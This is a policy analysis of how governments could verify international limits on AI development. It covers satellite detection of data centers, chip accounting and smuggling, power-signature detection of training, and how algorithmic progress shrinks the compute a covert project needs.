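The 10 MW limit depends heavily on one test. In 2025 Joshua Clymer published a program for recognizing data centers in satellite images. It found every site above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four smaller ones (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW). In a sample this small, luck could have affected the results. A program that finds half of all small sites would miss four in a row about 6 percent of the time, and one that misses a seventh of all large sites would find 20 in a row about 5 percent of the time. Koopmanschap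 and Barten acknowledge that they relied on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

Searching a country for data centers is harder than recognizing one in a picture. If a program examined a million buildings and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, analysts would have 1,000 false leads to check. An experienced imagery analyst is more pessimistic than Koopmanschap and Barten are in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a report from the Federation of American Scientists. She doubts that analysts can reliably find even very large data centers without first knowing roughly where they are, because the buildings can look too generic.

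Amazon's standard data center design supports her caution. The buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside, the feature analysts rely on most. Yet Epoch AI reports that one building can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's own AI chips, so a site can exceed 10 MW without obvious fans. Epoch's researchers expect the design to become less practical as chips produce more heat in the same space.

Electricity records offer a separate check because data centers draw power steadily day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency sites, some with capacities of up to 500 MW. An intelligence service would also need the records, which a rival's utilities are unlikely to hand over.

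Other sensors are more useful for confirming a suspected data center than for finding one. Aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites, but a government can close its airspace to them. Ground instruments placed near a site can pick up vibrations from its fans and compressors, even if it is underground. Thermal satellites may become more useful. A commercial one launched in March 2026 can distinguish heat sources about 3.5 meters across, enough to pick out individual buildings and some of their equipment.

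### How much researchers have located

Epoch AI's coverage has grown quickly. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reported that in November 2025 its database covered an estimated 15 percent of the AI compute that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. *Largest AI Data Center*, which uses the same data, put the share at 26 percent at the end of March 2026. By December 3, 2026, Epoch AI put it at 46 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. The interval is wide partly because nobody knows exactly how much AI compute exists.

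Much of the remainder is probably not secret. Epoch AI's researchers look for the largest sites first and mostly leave out sites that opened before 2024. They also warn that the many sites below 100 MW could together hold a lot of compute. An intelligence service with its own satellites, intercepts and informants should be able to find more than a small nonprofit working mainly from public sources.

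Most of the sites in the database are in the United States. Coverage is weaker for China, where a rival government would most want it. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used Epoch AI's data to compare countries, treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds and left planned Chinese sites out of its forecast because it lacked information about them.

Researchers can still study individual Chinese sites. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2. That comes to about 100,000 H100-equivalents. Chinese paperwork can also reveal plans. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* described projects that local authorities in Xinjiang and Qinghai had approved, although American rules barred the sale of those chips to China.

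A large data center takes long enough to build that outsiders have time to notice it. Epoch AI reports that the largest go from empty land to operation in under two years. Across the large sites in Epoch AI's database, construction takes from just over a year to about 3.6 years, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). Before the roof goes on, analysts may even be able to tell from the foundations how many rows of equipment the building will hold.

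Satellite images can also show that a developer's own account is wrong. The company Khazna announced a 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, in October 2024, but FAS documented fenced construction yards on the site in images from May 2024. Khazna said in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image taken that month showed that workers had not finished the foundations. The company had promised to open the data center by September 2025 and later moved completion of the first phase to December 2026.

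A developer can shorten this warning time by moving into an existing building. In 2024 xAI installed its first Colossus cluster in a disused appliance factory in Memphis and had it running in about four months. An observer watching for cleared land would have missed the start of that project but would have seen the gas turbines and cooling equipment that followed.

### Power use compared with uranium enrichment

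Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units, which reflect both how much uranium a plant processes and how far it separates the isotopes. Making enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb from natural uranium takes about 5,000 units. A modern centrifuge plant uses roughly 50 kilowatt-hours per unit, so a plant that makes one bomb's worth a year uses roughly 250,000 kilowatt-hours, a continuous draw of about 29 kW.

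Gaseous diffusion, an older method in which pumps push uranium gas through porous barriers, uses around 2,400 kilowatt-hours per unit, so the same output requires about 1.4 megawatts.

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws 10 MW, about 7 times as much as the diffusion plant and 350 times as much as the centrifuge plant. The centrifuge plant uses about as much power as 30 H100 chips. Older centrifuges are less efficient, but the difference would still be large. A large AI site is therefore easier to detect than a small centrifuge plant, at least by its heat and electricity use.

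This advantage depends on how much compute a dangerous project needs. If 100 H100-equivalents were enough, the site would draw 100 kW, not much more than the centrifuge plant. Better algorithms keep reducing the compute that a given capability requires.

Inspectors looking for an enrichment plant also have evidence besides electricity use. They can detect particles of enriched uranium, as they did at Kalaye Electric, but a data center leaves no comparable residue showing which computations its chips performed.

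### Counting chips as inspectors count uranium

Besides looking for buildings, nuclear inspectors keep accounts of nuclear material. They take a plant's opening stock, add what arrived, subtract what left, and compare the result with what they measure at the end. They call the difference "material unaccounted for."

The IAEA compares that difference with a "significant quantity," the approximate amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. For uranium enriched to less than 20 percent, which needs further enrichment for use in a bomb, it is 75 kilograms of uranium-235.

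Small percentage errors in measurement become serious at large plants. If a plant processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and inspectors can measure it to within 1 percent, their uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. This is one reason inspectors also use cameras and seals.

Chips are easier to count than plutonium, which can stick to pipes or end up in waste. Chip production is also unusually concentrated. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the high-speed memory that AI chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could currently build a secret factory for frontier AI chips. Iraq and Iran were able to build enrichment equipment in secret, so in this respect AI is easier to track than nuclear weapons programs.

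Inspectors do not yet keep such accounts for chips. Outsiders must reconstruct them from companies' sales figures, analysts' estimates and news reports, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Both figures are probably in H100-equivalents rather than individual chips, since *Largest AI Data Center* gives the same worldwide total in that unit.

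Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million to China without naming the owners. The other 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace most of these too, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

The limit is less reliable than it sounds, because knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is, and a government could quietly take over chips owned by a known domestic company. China also has a growing supply of domestic chips. Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's leading source of AI compute, at least by rated speed, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Foreign governments can get sales and export records for Nvidia's chips far more easily than for Huawei's.

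A bookkeeping error can also be as large as the amount that investigators are looking for. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) reports that in April 2026, researchers found they had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "other" category, which had added about a million H100-equivalents, or 5 percent, to the world total. The stock is also growing fast. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone. If investigators' percentage error stays the same, the number of chips they could overlook grows with the stock.

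Governments have not agreed on a significant quantity for chips. Of the proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compare, one would ban clusters faster than roughly 5,000 H100s, another would ban those faster than roughly 50,000, and a third would monitor any cluster with more than the capacity of 16. A million unaccounted-for H100-equivalents would be enough for 20 clusters at the highest of these limits or more than 60,000 at the lowest.

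### Chips smuggled to China

American export controls are a practical test of chip tracking. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, reported that smugglers have evaded the rules with shell companies and false labels, sometimes describing the chips as tea or toys. Its researchers searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips.

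Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's total compute. Because many of the smuggled chips were newer and faster than the H100, the median estimate corresponds to about 466,000 actual chips.

The researchers estimated the total in two ways. First, they added up cases of chips leaving legal channels that were reported in indictments and investigative journalism. In the largest, American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. In another, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at the company's sites. Together, the cases came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents.

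They then adjusted for false allegations, chips that never reached China, and undetected smuggling. This gave a median of 530,000.

The second estimate was based on the Chinese black market. It multiplied the likely number of sellers by the number of chips each might sell in a year, then added chips that buyers had imported without a dealer. The median was 700,000. The final range came from running thousands of simulations with different values for the uncertain numbers and combining the two sets of results.

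The two estimates roughly agree, but both rely heavily on guesswork. For the first, the researchers assumed that investigators had detected between 10 and 80 percent of the smuggling, with a median of 25 percent. They based this partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not resemble those for chip smuggling. Most of the smuggling is already public if the true rate is near 80 percent, but smugglers may have supplied more than half of China's AI compute if it is near 10 percent.

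Later investigations support the conclusion that smuggling is substantial, but they don't narrow the range much. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports trade data consistent with more than $3 billion worth of chips entering China through Malaysia. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, found 50 shipments worth $13.4 million passing through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. It also found Chinese universities and research institutions buying restricted chips. Its analysts counted only chips explicitly named in the records, so they considered their total almost certainly too low.

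Many buyers of smuggled chips are ordinary companies, so the chips are not necessarily part of a covert project. Dealers advertise openly because selling the chips is legal inside China. Still, hundreds of thousands of chips entered China despite US efforts to stop them, and investigators learned of many of them only months or years later.

### Chips diverted before an agreement

A state that expected an agreement to limit AI might set chips aside before it began. In a supplement to its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that China could secretly acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute (an 80 percent confidence interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The group assumed that China started a year before the agreement and that both governments acted competently. Members of the team had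 differing intuitions about the estimate.

The group's median was about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that the United States would detect the project. In one branch of the scenario, the covert project has about 500,000, while the world has around 200 million at the start of 2029. Investigators who knew only the totals would have to count the world's chips to within 0.25% to notice the missing 500,000.

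They would have a better chance of finding the building. At the efficiency of the largest sites in 2026, 500,000 H100-equivalents would draw roughly 400 MW, 40 times the power draw below which satellite detection starts to fail. The state would have to disguise the site or divide it into smaller ones.

### Disguised and scattered sites

A government that wants to hide a data center can disguise it, put it underground or power it without the public grid. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that even a careful search could not rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although a site near the upper end of that range would be difficult to conceal. They also stress that researchers have studied deliberate concealment very little. Their detection limits mostly apply to data centers whose owners are not trying to hide them.

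AI training is harder to divide between sites than uranium enrichment. Centrifuge plants in different places can each enrich uranium without communicating. But during a normal training run, the chips must exchange corrections to the model after every step, so engineers put them close together and connect them with very fast cables.

Researchers have found they can reduce this traffic by having each site train its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their changes. In 2023, a Google DeepMind team used this approach, called DiLoCo, to train small language models across eight groups of chips. The models performed about as well as normally trained ones, while the groups exchanged 500 times less data. A drop in efficiency matters more to developers of the largest models, but a state might accept it in exchange for secrecy.

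A state could therefore replace one 100 MW site with a hundred 1 MW sites, each of which would look like an ordinary commercial building from above. It would then need more buildings, deliveries and technicians, and the sites would have to exchange data that used to stay inside one building. If each site independently had a 3 percent chance of exposure, outsiders would have a 95 percent chance of discovering at least one. They would still have to recognize it as part of a larger project, since a 1 MW data center is not suspicious by itself.

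## Knowing what a commercial data center is used for

Analysts who have found a data center and estimated its chips know how much computing it could do, but not what it is used for. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services sites in the Middle East. According to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), Iranian state media claimed the Bahrain site was targeted because it supported American military and intelligence operations. Analysts could not have checked that claim by looking at the building.

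A data center's chips can run a finished model for customers (called inference), run small experiments, or train a frontier model. Switching between these jobs requires only new software instructions, and an owner can hand the chips to a different tenant by changing who may log in. Neither change alters the building, its fans or its power lines.

Analysts disagree about how computing divides between training and inference, even across the open commercial industry. Brookings notes that reliable figures are hard to obtain. The International Energy Agency reported in 2026 that AI's energy use had shifted decisively from training to inference. McKinsey, a consulting firm, expected inference to overtake training only in 2027. The Electric Power Research Institute and Epoch AI concluded in August 2025 that the trend was unclear.

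*Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore treats accounting for the use of known data centers as a separate task from finding hidden ones.

### Distinguishability and integration

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe asked why states have managed to limit some weapons by agreement but not others. They scored 24 military technologies on two properties.

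Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. It depends on four attributes:

- Physical characteristics: whether the military version looks different.
- Development pathway: whether it needs different equipment and production methods.
- Deployment pattern: whether armed forces place and operate it differently.
- Conversion speed: how quickly an owner could turn the civilian version into the military one.

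Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. It depends on how many uses the technology has and on its marginal cost, the cost of one more unit, because cheap technologies spread further. High integration makes inspections riskier for the host, since inspectors checking one weapon can learn about many other things.

States have the best chance of agreeing on limits when a technology has few uses and its military versions are easy to distinguish from civilian ones. If it has few uses but is hard to distinguish, states need intrusive inspections but can usually tolerate them. If it is widespread but easy to distinguish, as warships are, states can rely on their own intelligence and restrict inspectors. Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of widespread and hard to distinguish a "dead zone," because states need inspections but fear what inspectors would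 learn.

| Technology | Distinguishability | Integration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile silos, since about 1970 | High | Low | Limits that each side could check with its own satellites |
| Uranium enrichment plants | Low | Low | A treaty with intrusive inspections |
| Fermenters and other biotechnology, since 1953 | Low | Low in armed forces, high in the economy | A treaty with no inspection system |
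| AI data centers | Low | High | Vaynman and Volpe expect attempts at limits to fail |

### How well the placements hold up

A missile silo has no civilian use, but long-range rockets were once hard to classify as civilian or military. By 1962 American analysts had identified the main Soviet space-launch facilities, but they reported that the space program and the missile force used the same boosters and launch sites. In 1964 the two governments discussed a freeze on missiles. The Americans wanted to inspect both space-launch and missile sites, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed.

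The Soviets later moved their missiles into hardened silos, while their space rockets grew larger and kept using well-known launch pads. By 1971, American analysts could easily tell the two apart. Some scholars credit better satellites for the agreements that followed, but Vaynman and Volpe point out that the 1971 estimate cited physical differences between the rockets. The table's placement of silos is therefore correct, but only because of how the Soviets chose to deploy their missiles.

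An enrichment plant can make reactor fuel and bomb material with the same machines. An American official wrote in 1967 that outsiders could often locate nuclear facilities, but that what went on inside was "usually impossible to determine without inspection." The same is largely true of data centers. Still, enrichment plants are somewhat easier to classify than their low score suggests. Fordow's small size was evidence against a civilian purpose, and inspectors inside a plant can measure how highly enriched the uranium is, while chips leave no residue to test.

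The low integration score for nuclear technology fits the historical record better. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviets would use international inspectors for industrial espionage, but only in the nuclear industry. They also saw that inspections could reassure Moscow that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb.

The theory does not fully explain the case of fermenters. Vaynman and Volpe give chemical technology the same scores as modern biotechnology, yet the Chemical Weapons Convention has an intrusive inspection system and the Biological Weapons Convention has none. Something besides the theory's two variables must explain the difference. Mark Daley notes in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that negotiations over biological inspections also failed because of disputes over commercial confidentiality, biodefense and export controls.

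Vaynman and Volpe excluded technologies that are not weapons in themselves and did not score AI data centers directly. In an online appendix, however, they rated high-performance computers and semiconductors as having low distinguishability and high integration, and they expect the same of AI.

Data centers score low on distinguishability for three of the four attributes. Military and commercial models can run on the same chips, developers train them by the same methods, and an owner can switch from one to the other quickly. The physical attribute is harder to score. Vaynman and Volpe's scale runs from "small/identical" to "large/different," but a frontier data center is large and looks identical whether its use is military or commercial, so an outsider can easily see it without knowing what it is for.

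The high integration score applies less to the largest training sites. AI is used throughout the economy, but only a few organizations can afford sites of that size, so it is possible to compile a list of suspects.

A rival government may fear a frontier model that a company trains for ordinary commercial sale, because the company's government could later use that model for military work. Distinguishing military from civilian use would not address that fear. The rival would need to distinguish a frontier training run from routine computing, which Vaynman and Volpe did not score.

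Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, wrote in August 2026 that frontier compute "sits uneasily between" missile silos and biotechnology. Like a silo, a training cluster is large and fixed in place, and it depends on a concentrated supply chain. As with a fermenter, the same machines may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs. To check whether a training run stayed below an agreed limit, monitors might want to see how the chips are connected, how busy they are and what they are running. Those details would also show how quickly the country could mobilize its computing power.

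Daley's position is more accurate than a single "dead zone" label for the largest data centers, because their size gives outsiders a starting point for working out what they are used for. It is too optimistic for smaller data centers, which are harder to spot than a missile silo and whose purpose is as ambiguous as a fermenter's. Daley also cautions that training compute is only a temporary guide to capability.

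### What outsiders can infer about the work

Power use is the most direct physical evidence of what chips are doing. In a large training run, the chips pause about once a second to exchange results, so their power use rises and falls in step. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* explains that these swings add up across a site and reach its connection to the electricity grid. At the scale of Oracle's cloud business, they can be tens or hundreds of megawatts. Chips that answer customers' requests usually produce a less regular pattern, because the requests arrive at different times.

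Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter on a site's main power supply could detect this rhythm. When the operator did not try to hide it, their method recognized at least 96 percent of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The meter needed to take only two readings a second.

These results come from simulated data because companies keep measurements from whole facilities private. The simulation's model of training follows published measurements, but the researchers built the model of inference themselves and have not checked it against a real site. Their method detects a repeating schedule rather than training itself, so it might flag a company that processes a large batch of documents overnight. It might also flag a small training run that an agreement permits, because it cannot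 measure the size of a run.

A satellite that occasionally photographs a building's heat cannot track a one-second cycle in power use. Tracking it requires a meter on the power supply or detailed readings from the utility. Operators also have reason to smooth out these power swings, because they can damage equipment and destabilize the grid. A weak cycle is therefore poor evidence that no training is taking place.

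Researchers with closer access can identify the work more directly. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings as it ran 17 open-weight models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI computing with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were new to it. The clearest sign of training was the chip updating the model's weights, which does not happen during inference.

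*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes software that detects training without a probe. The software uses readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as temperature, power draw and memory use, taken once a second. Across nine chip models, it separated training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy, though it wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the other work as training. Someone who controls the machines has to supply the readings.

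The techniques are promising, but a foreign intelligence service would normally lack the access they require. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes several ways for cooperating governments to provide it, including devices that intercept data passing between chips and secure activity logs on the chips themselves. Many of these tools do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested. The paper also lists national intelligence as an option that a government may be able to pursue alone, but rates its effectiveness as unclear.

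Without such access, analysts have to rely on clues about what a site is suited to. Big orders of fast networking equipment suggest that the owner wants to be able to train a large model. Brookings explains that inference benefits from being close to users, whereas training depends much less on location. A huge site far from any city might therefore be for training, but its owner may just have wanted cheap electricity. A site built for training can also serve customers once training ends.

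Contracts and ownership records can reveal who controls the chips. A lease that names the tenant and the amount of capacity makes it much clearer whose program analysts are looking at, but it doesn't have to specify what the tenant will run.

### Rented chips in other countries

When developers rent chips abroad, a data center's location does not show whose AI program it supports. A state that has uranium enriched abroad must still ship the material home, but a developer that rents chips can send instructions over the internet and receive the finished model as a file. If a Chinese developer rented chips in Malaysia, a satellite survey of China would miss that computing, and a survey of Malaysia might count it as Malaysian.

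The US has had to adapt its export rules to this problem. In May 2025 the US government announced that it would not enforce a Biden administration rule governing worldwide access to AI chips. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported that this may have allowed Chinese AI companies to obtain advanced Nvidia chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. On May 31, 2026, BIS, the US export-control agency, issued guidance that sellers need a license whenever the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, wherever the chips are going (BIS, 2026).

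NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* noted that it was unclear how many chips had been exported in the intervening year. The guidance did not require data centers to stop using chips they already had.

Renting is harder to control than buying because the owner of the chips may have no Chinese connection. In November, BIS (2026) issued a rule, effective November 19, intended to stop companies from getting around the restrictions through data centers in third countries. Sellers now need a license to supply advanced chips for data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with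 an exception for qualifying American companies.

To apply the rule, officials must learn from business records who a tenant's ultimate parent is and how much computing the tenant receives. An earlier rule from January 2026 already relied on such records. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, sellers seeking licenses to export certain chips to China had to meet requirements on identifying customers and controlling remote access.

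Licensing could therefore give American officials information that satellites cannot. It will work less well if a tenant hides behind a shell company, as chip smugglers have done, or if the data center uses Chinese chips made without American suppliers. Other governments do not automatically see the licensing records.

### One order of chips, two explanations

Suppose a telecommunications company with close ties to its government orders 100,000 H100-equivalents and announces a national cloud service for hospitals, banks and universities. Those chips could complete a training run of about 10²⁷ FLOP in five months, so they would also suit a rush to train a frontier model. Either plan would require a large building, fast networking and skilled engineers.

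Two analysts study the order. One thinks the government is cautious and puts the chance of a frontier project at 5 percent. The other has followed its leaders' speeches about winning the AI race and starts at 50 percent. Both think the government would place such an order 90 percent of the time if it planned a frontier project and 60 percent of the time if it planned only a cloud service. The order is therefore 1.5 times as likely with a frontier project as with only a cloud service, which raises their estimates only slightly, to about 7 percent and 60 percent.

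They next obtain a power reading that indicates training. Assume the meter performs as well as it did in Kimpson and colleagues' simulations, detecting 96 percent of training runs and wrongly flagging 1 percent of other work. Cloud customers train models too. If there is a 50 percent chance that an ordinary cloud service has a detectable training job running at the time, the meter would flag it 48.5 percent of the time, so the reading is only about twice as likely if the data center is running a frontier project. If cloud services never trained models, the reading would be 96 times as likely under a frontier project and would nearly settle the question.

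| Chance of a frontier project | First analyst | Second analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Before the order | 5% | 50% |
| After the order | 7% | 60% |
| After the power reading, if cloud services never train models | 88% | 99% |
| After the power reading, if half of them would be training | 14% | 75% |

In the last row, the analysts still disagree, although they have the same evidence and neither has made a mistake in reasoning. The evidence fits both explanations, so their conclusions depend on their starting beliefs. The second analyst could repeat the error made over Iraq's "mobile laboratories," while the first could repeat the one made over Biopreparat, which did real medical work alongside its weapons work.

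More evidence of chips or training would not help analysts much, because they would expect to find both whether a data center's use is commercial or not. They need evidence that distinguishes between the two explanations, such as whether hospitals and banks are using most of the machines.

### What a commercial industry gives away

Commercial AI developers leave evidence of their work that a secret weapons program would not. They need customers, so they advertise what their models can do and let the public try them. They buy from suppliers that report their own sales, and they ask investors for enormous sums. Brookings notes that several frontier developers depend on private capital and that Gulf states have invested sovereign wealth in AI infrastructure. A foreign government that invests in a data center may get to see its plans.

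Public companies must also publish accounts, which can reveal spending, debts and long-term commitments to rent computing power. Analysts can compare those accounts with suppliers' figures and satellite images. A similar comparison exposed the missing chips at Megaspeed. Nobody outside Iraq could have compared the calutron program's accounts with its suppliers'.

A widely used technology involves many outsiders who hold useful records, and an intelligence service can collect from them without inspecting anything. The more a developer depends on foreign suppliers and customers, the more of those records lie beyond its government's control. This is an important objection to a pessimistic reading of Vaynman and Volpe's framework. They treat high integration mainly as an obstacle, because it makes inspections reveal more than the host can accept.

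Commercial records are best at showing who owns the chips and how much they cost, and show much less about how a company uses them in a particular month. Annual or quarterly accounts combine many activities, and a five-month training run could finish before the relevant figures appear. State-owned and privately held companies may publish much less. Company announcements can also be wrong, as Khazna's were about its site in Ajman.

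A large developer could also devote part of its capacity to an undisclosed project without making its accounts look unusual. A developer with a million H100-equivalents could assign 100,000 to the project and still use 90 percent for its known business. UN inspectors uncovered Iraq's biological program partly by comparing the country's imports of growth medium with its civilian needs. A similar comparison is harder for AI because developers openly use many chips for research that brings in no immediate revenue, and no outsider knows how many chips that research should need.

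## Algorithmic advances that leave no physical trace

Two developers with identical data centers can build very different models if one has better algorithms. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability. Even an accurate count of their chips would not reveal this difference.

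### Two advances and how they spread

An algorithmic advance is a change of method that lets developers reach a given capability with less compute. It may change the model's structure, training procedure or training data.

The best-known example is the Transformer, a model design that researchers at Google published in 2017. Earlier language models called LSTMs processed a text one word at a time and kept a running summary. A Transformer compares each word directly with other words and can process a whole passage at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel. Almost all leading language models now use some version of this design.

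Another advance concerns how to divide a compute budget between model size and training data. The compute in a training run is roughly proportional to model size multiplied by the amount of training data. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI advised developers to put most of any budget increase into larger models. In 2022 a DeepMind team, which trained a model called Chinchilla, found that size and data should grow in equal proportion. With 100 times as much compute, a developer should build a model 10 times as large and train it on 10 times as much data.

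Anyone could learn about the Transformer from a public paper. The Chinchilla rule fits in a sentence, so an engineer could pass it on in conversation. Other advances are small files of code. Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, has said some secrets worth $100 million are "a few lines of code," according to Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Says Spies Are After $100 Million AI Secrets*.

### How fast a project can shrink

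Suppose a capability requires an amount of compute C today, and algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor g each year. After t years, the same capability requires

C(t) = C / gᵗ

The time it takes for the requirement to fall from C to a smaller amount D is therefore log(C/D) / log(g).

If the compute needed for a project falls by a factor of g each year, a project that now needs 100,000 H100-equivalents for five months would need only 10,000 after about 2.1 years if g is 3 (log(10) / log(3) is 2.1), or after one year if g is 10. Satellite searches start to fail at roughly that size. Another tenfold reduction, to 1,000, would take the same amount of time again.

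The formula applies to a fixed capability, but frontier models keep becoming more capable. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Training a frontier model therefore takes more and more compute, even as it becomes easier to match an older model in secret.

A hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents has 1/150 the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the largest known data center. If a developer used all of Colossus 2 to train a model, the hidden site could eventually match that model with a run of the same length, because algorithmic advances reduce the compute needed. The wait would be about 4.6 years if the compute needed fell by a factor of 3 each year (g = 3), or 2.2 years if it fell by a factor of 10 (g = 10). By then, the leading developer would probably have a more capable model.

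How much this matters depends on what a government fears. A government that fears a rival will overtake the leading developers can still look for very large sites, but if it fears a specific ability, such as helping people make a biological weapon, the project it needs to find gets smaller every year.

### Estimates of g

The standard historical estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which found that for language models from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That makes g about 2.7, usually rounded to 3, with a range of roughly 1.8 to 6.3.

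Several later estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) put the results of 38 tests on a common scale to compare older and newer models. Its main method gave a g of about 6, and two alternatives gave 10 and 20.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) used models from 2023 to 2025 to estimate how quickly the training compute needed for a given capability falls. The institute's researchers have drafted an international agreement to halt frontier AI development. For each capability level, the author drew a trend line through the models that had set a new low for the compute needed to reach it. Across these trends, the median yearly reduction was 16-fold and a weighted average was 60-fold. The author expected about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80 percent interval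 of 2 to 200.

In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gave a best guess of 10, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50.

Two estimates from the fall of 2026 are much lower. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* trained small models using public methods and data sets from each year between 2019 and 2025, and found that efficiency improved by a factor of only 1.57 a year. Over the whole period, better data accounted for a 12-fold gain and better model designs for a 3.7-fold gain.

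In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) pooled four estimates and got about 2.5, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. His main input was the fall in the compute needed to *run* a model that gets a fixed score on a science test, so the result describes training less directly.

| Estimate | g | Time from 100,000 to 10,000 H100-equivalents | Time from 100,000 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
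| Dwarkesh Podcast, small pre-training runs | 1.57 | 5.1 years | 10.2 years |
| Tadepalli, pooled estimate | 2.5 | 2.5 years | 5 years |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, rounded | 3 | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 | 1 year | 2 years |
| MIRI, expected value | 20 | 9 months | 1.5 years |

The estimates differ partly because the data are thin. Developers often keep their training compute secret, so a trend line may be based on only a few models. Epoch AI gives the absurd example of a trend drawn from two models, xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for a year, g would be about 240 million.

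The researchers also measured different things. The Dwarkesh Podcast experiment left out post-training, artificially generated data and any method that helps only in large runs, so its result is probably too low for AI development as a whole. MIRI's trend lines include models that may have been trained on a stronger model's outputs, but don't count the compute used to build the stronger model, so they are a poor measure of progress at the frontier. But a covert project trying to catch up could do the same, so the higher figures may be a better guide to how quickly it could reduce the compute it needs.

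### Many ideas need only a few chips

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines how much compute researchers need to develop a new idea. It lists 36 advances used in pre-training two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Barnett used the paper that introduced each advance to estimate how many operations the experiments took and how fast the hardware was.

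About half of the advances would have been possible on hardware no faster than eight H100s, and about half with no more compute than OpenAI used to train its 2019 model GPT-2. GPT-2's training took around 10²¹ FLOP, which eight H100s could perform in less than four days at 40 percent of their peak speed.

The Transformer needed even less. Its inventors trained their models on a single machine with eight older chips, which together were less than a tenth as fast as one H100. By Barnett's estimate, all the experiments in their paper took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so one H100 could repeat them in a little over a day.

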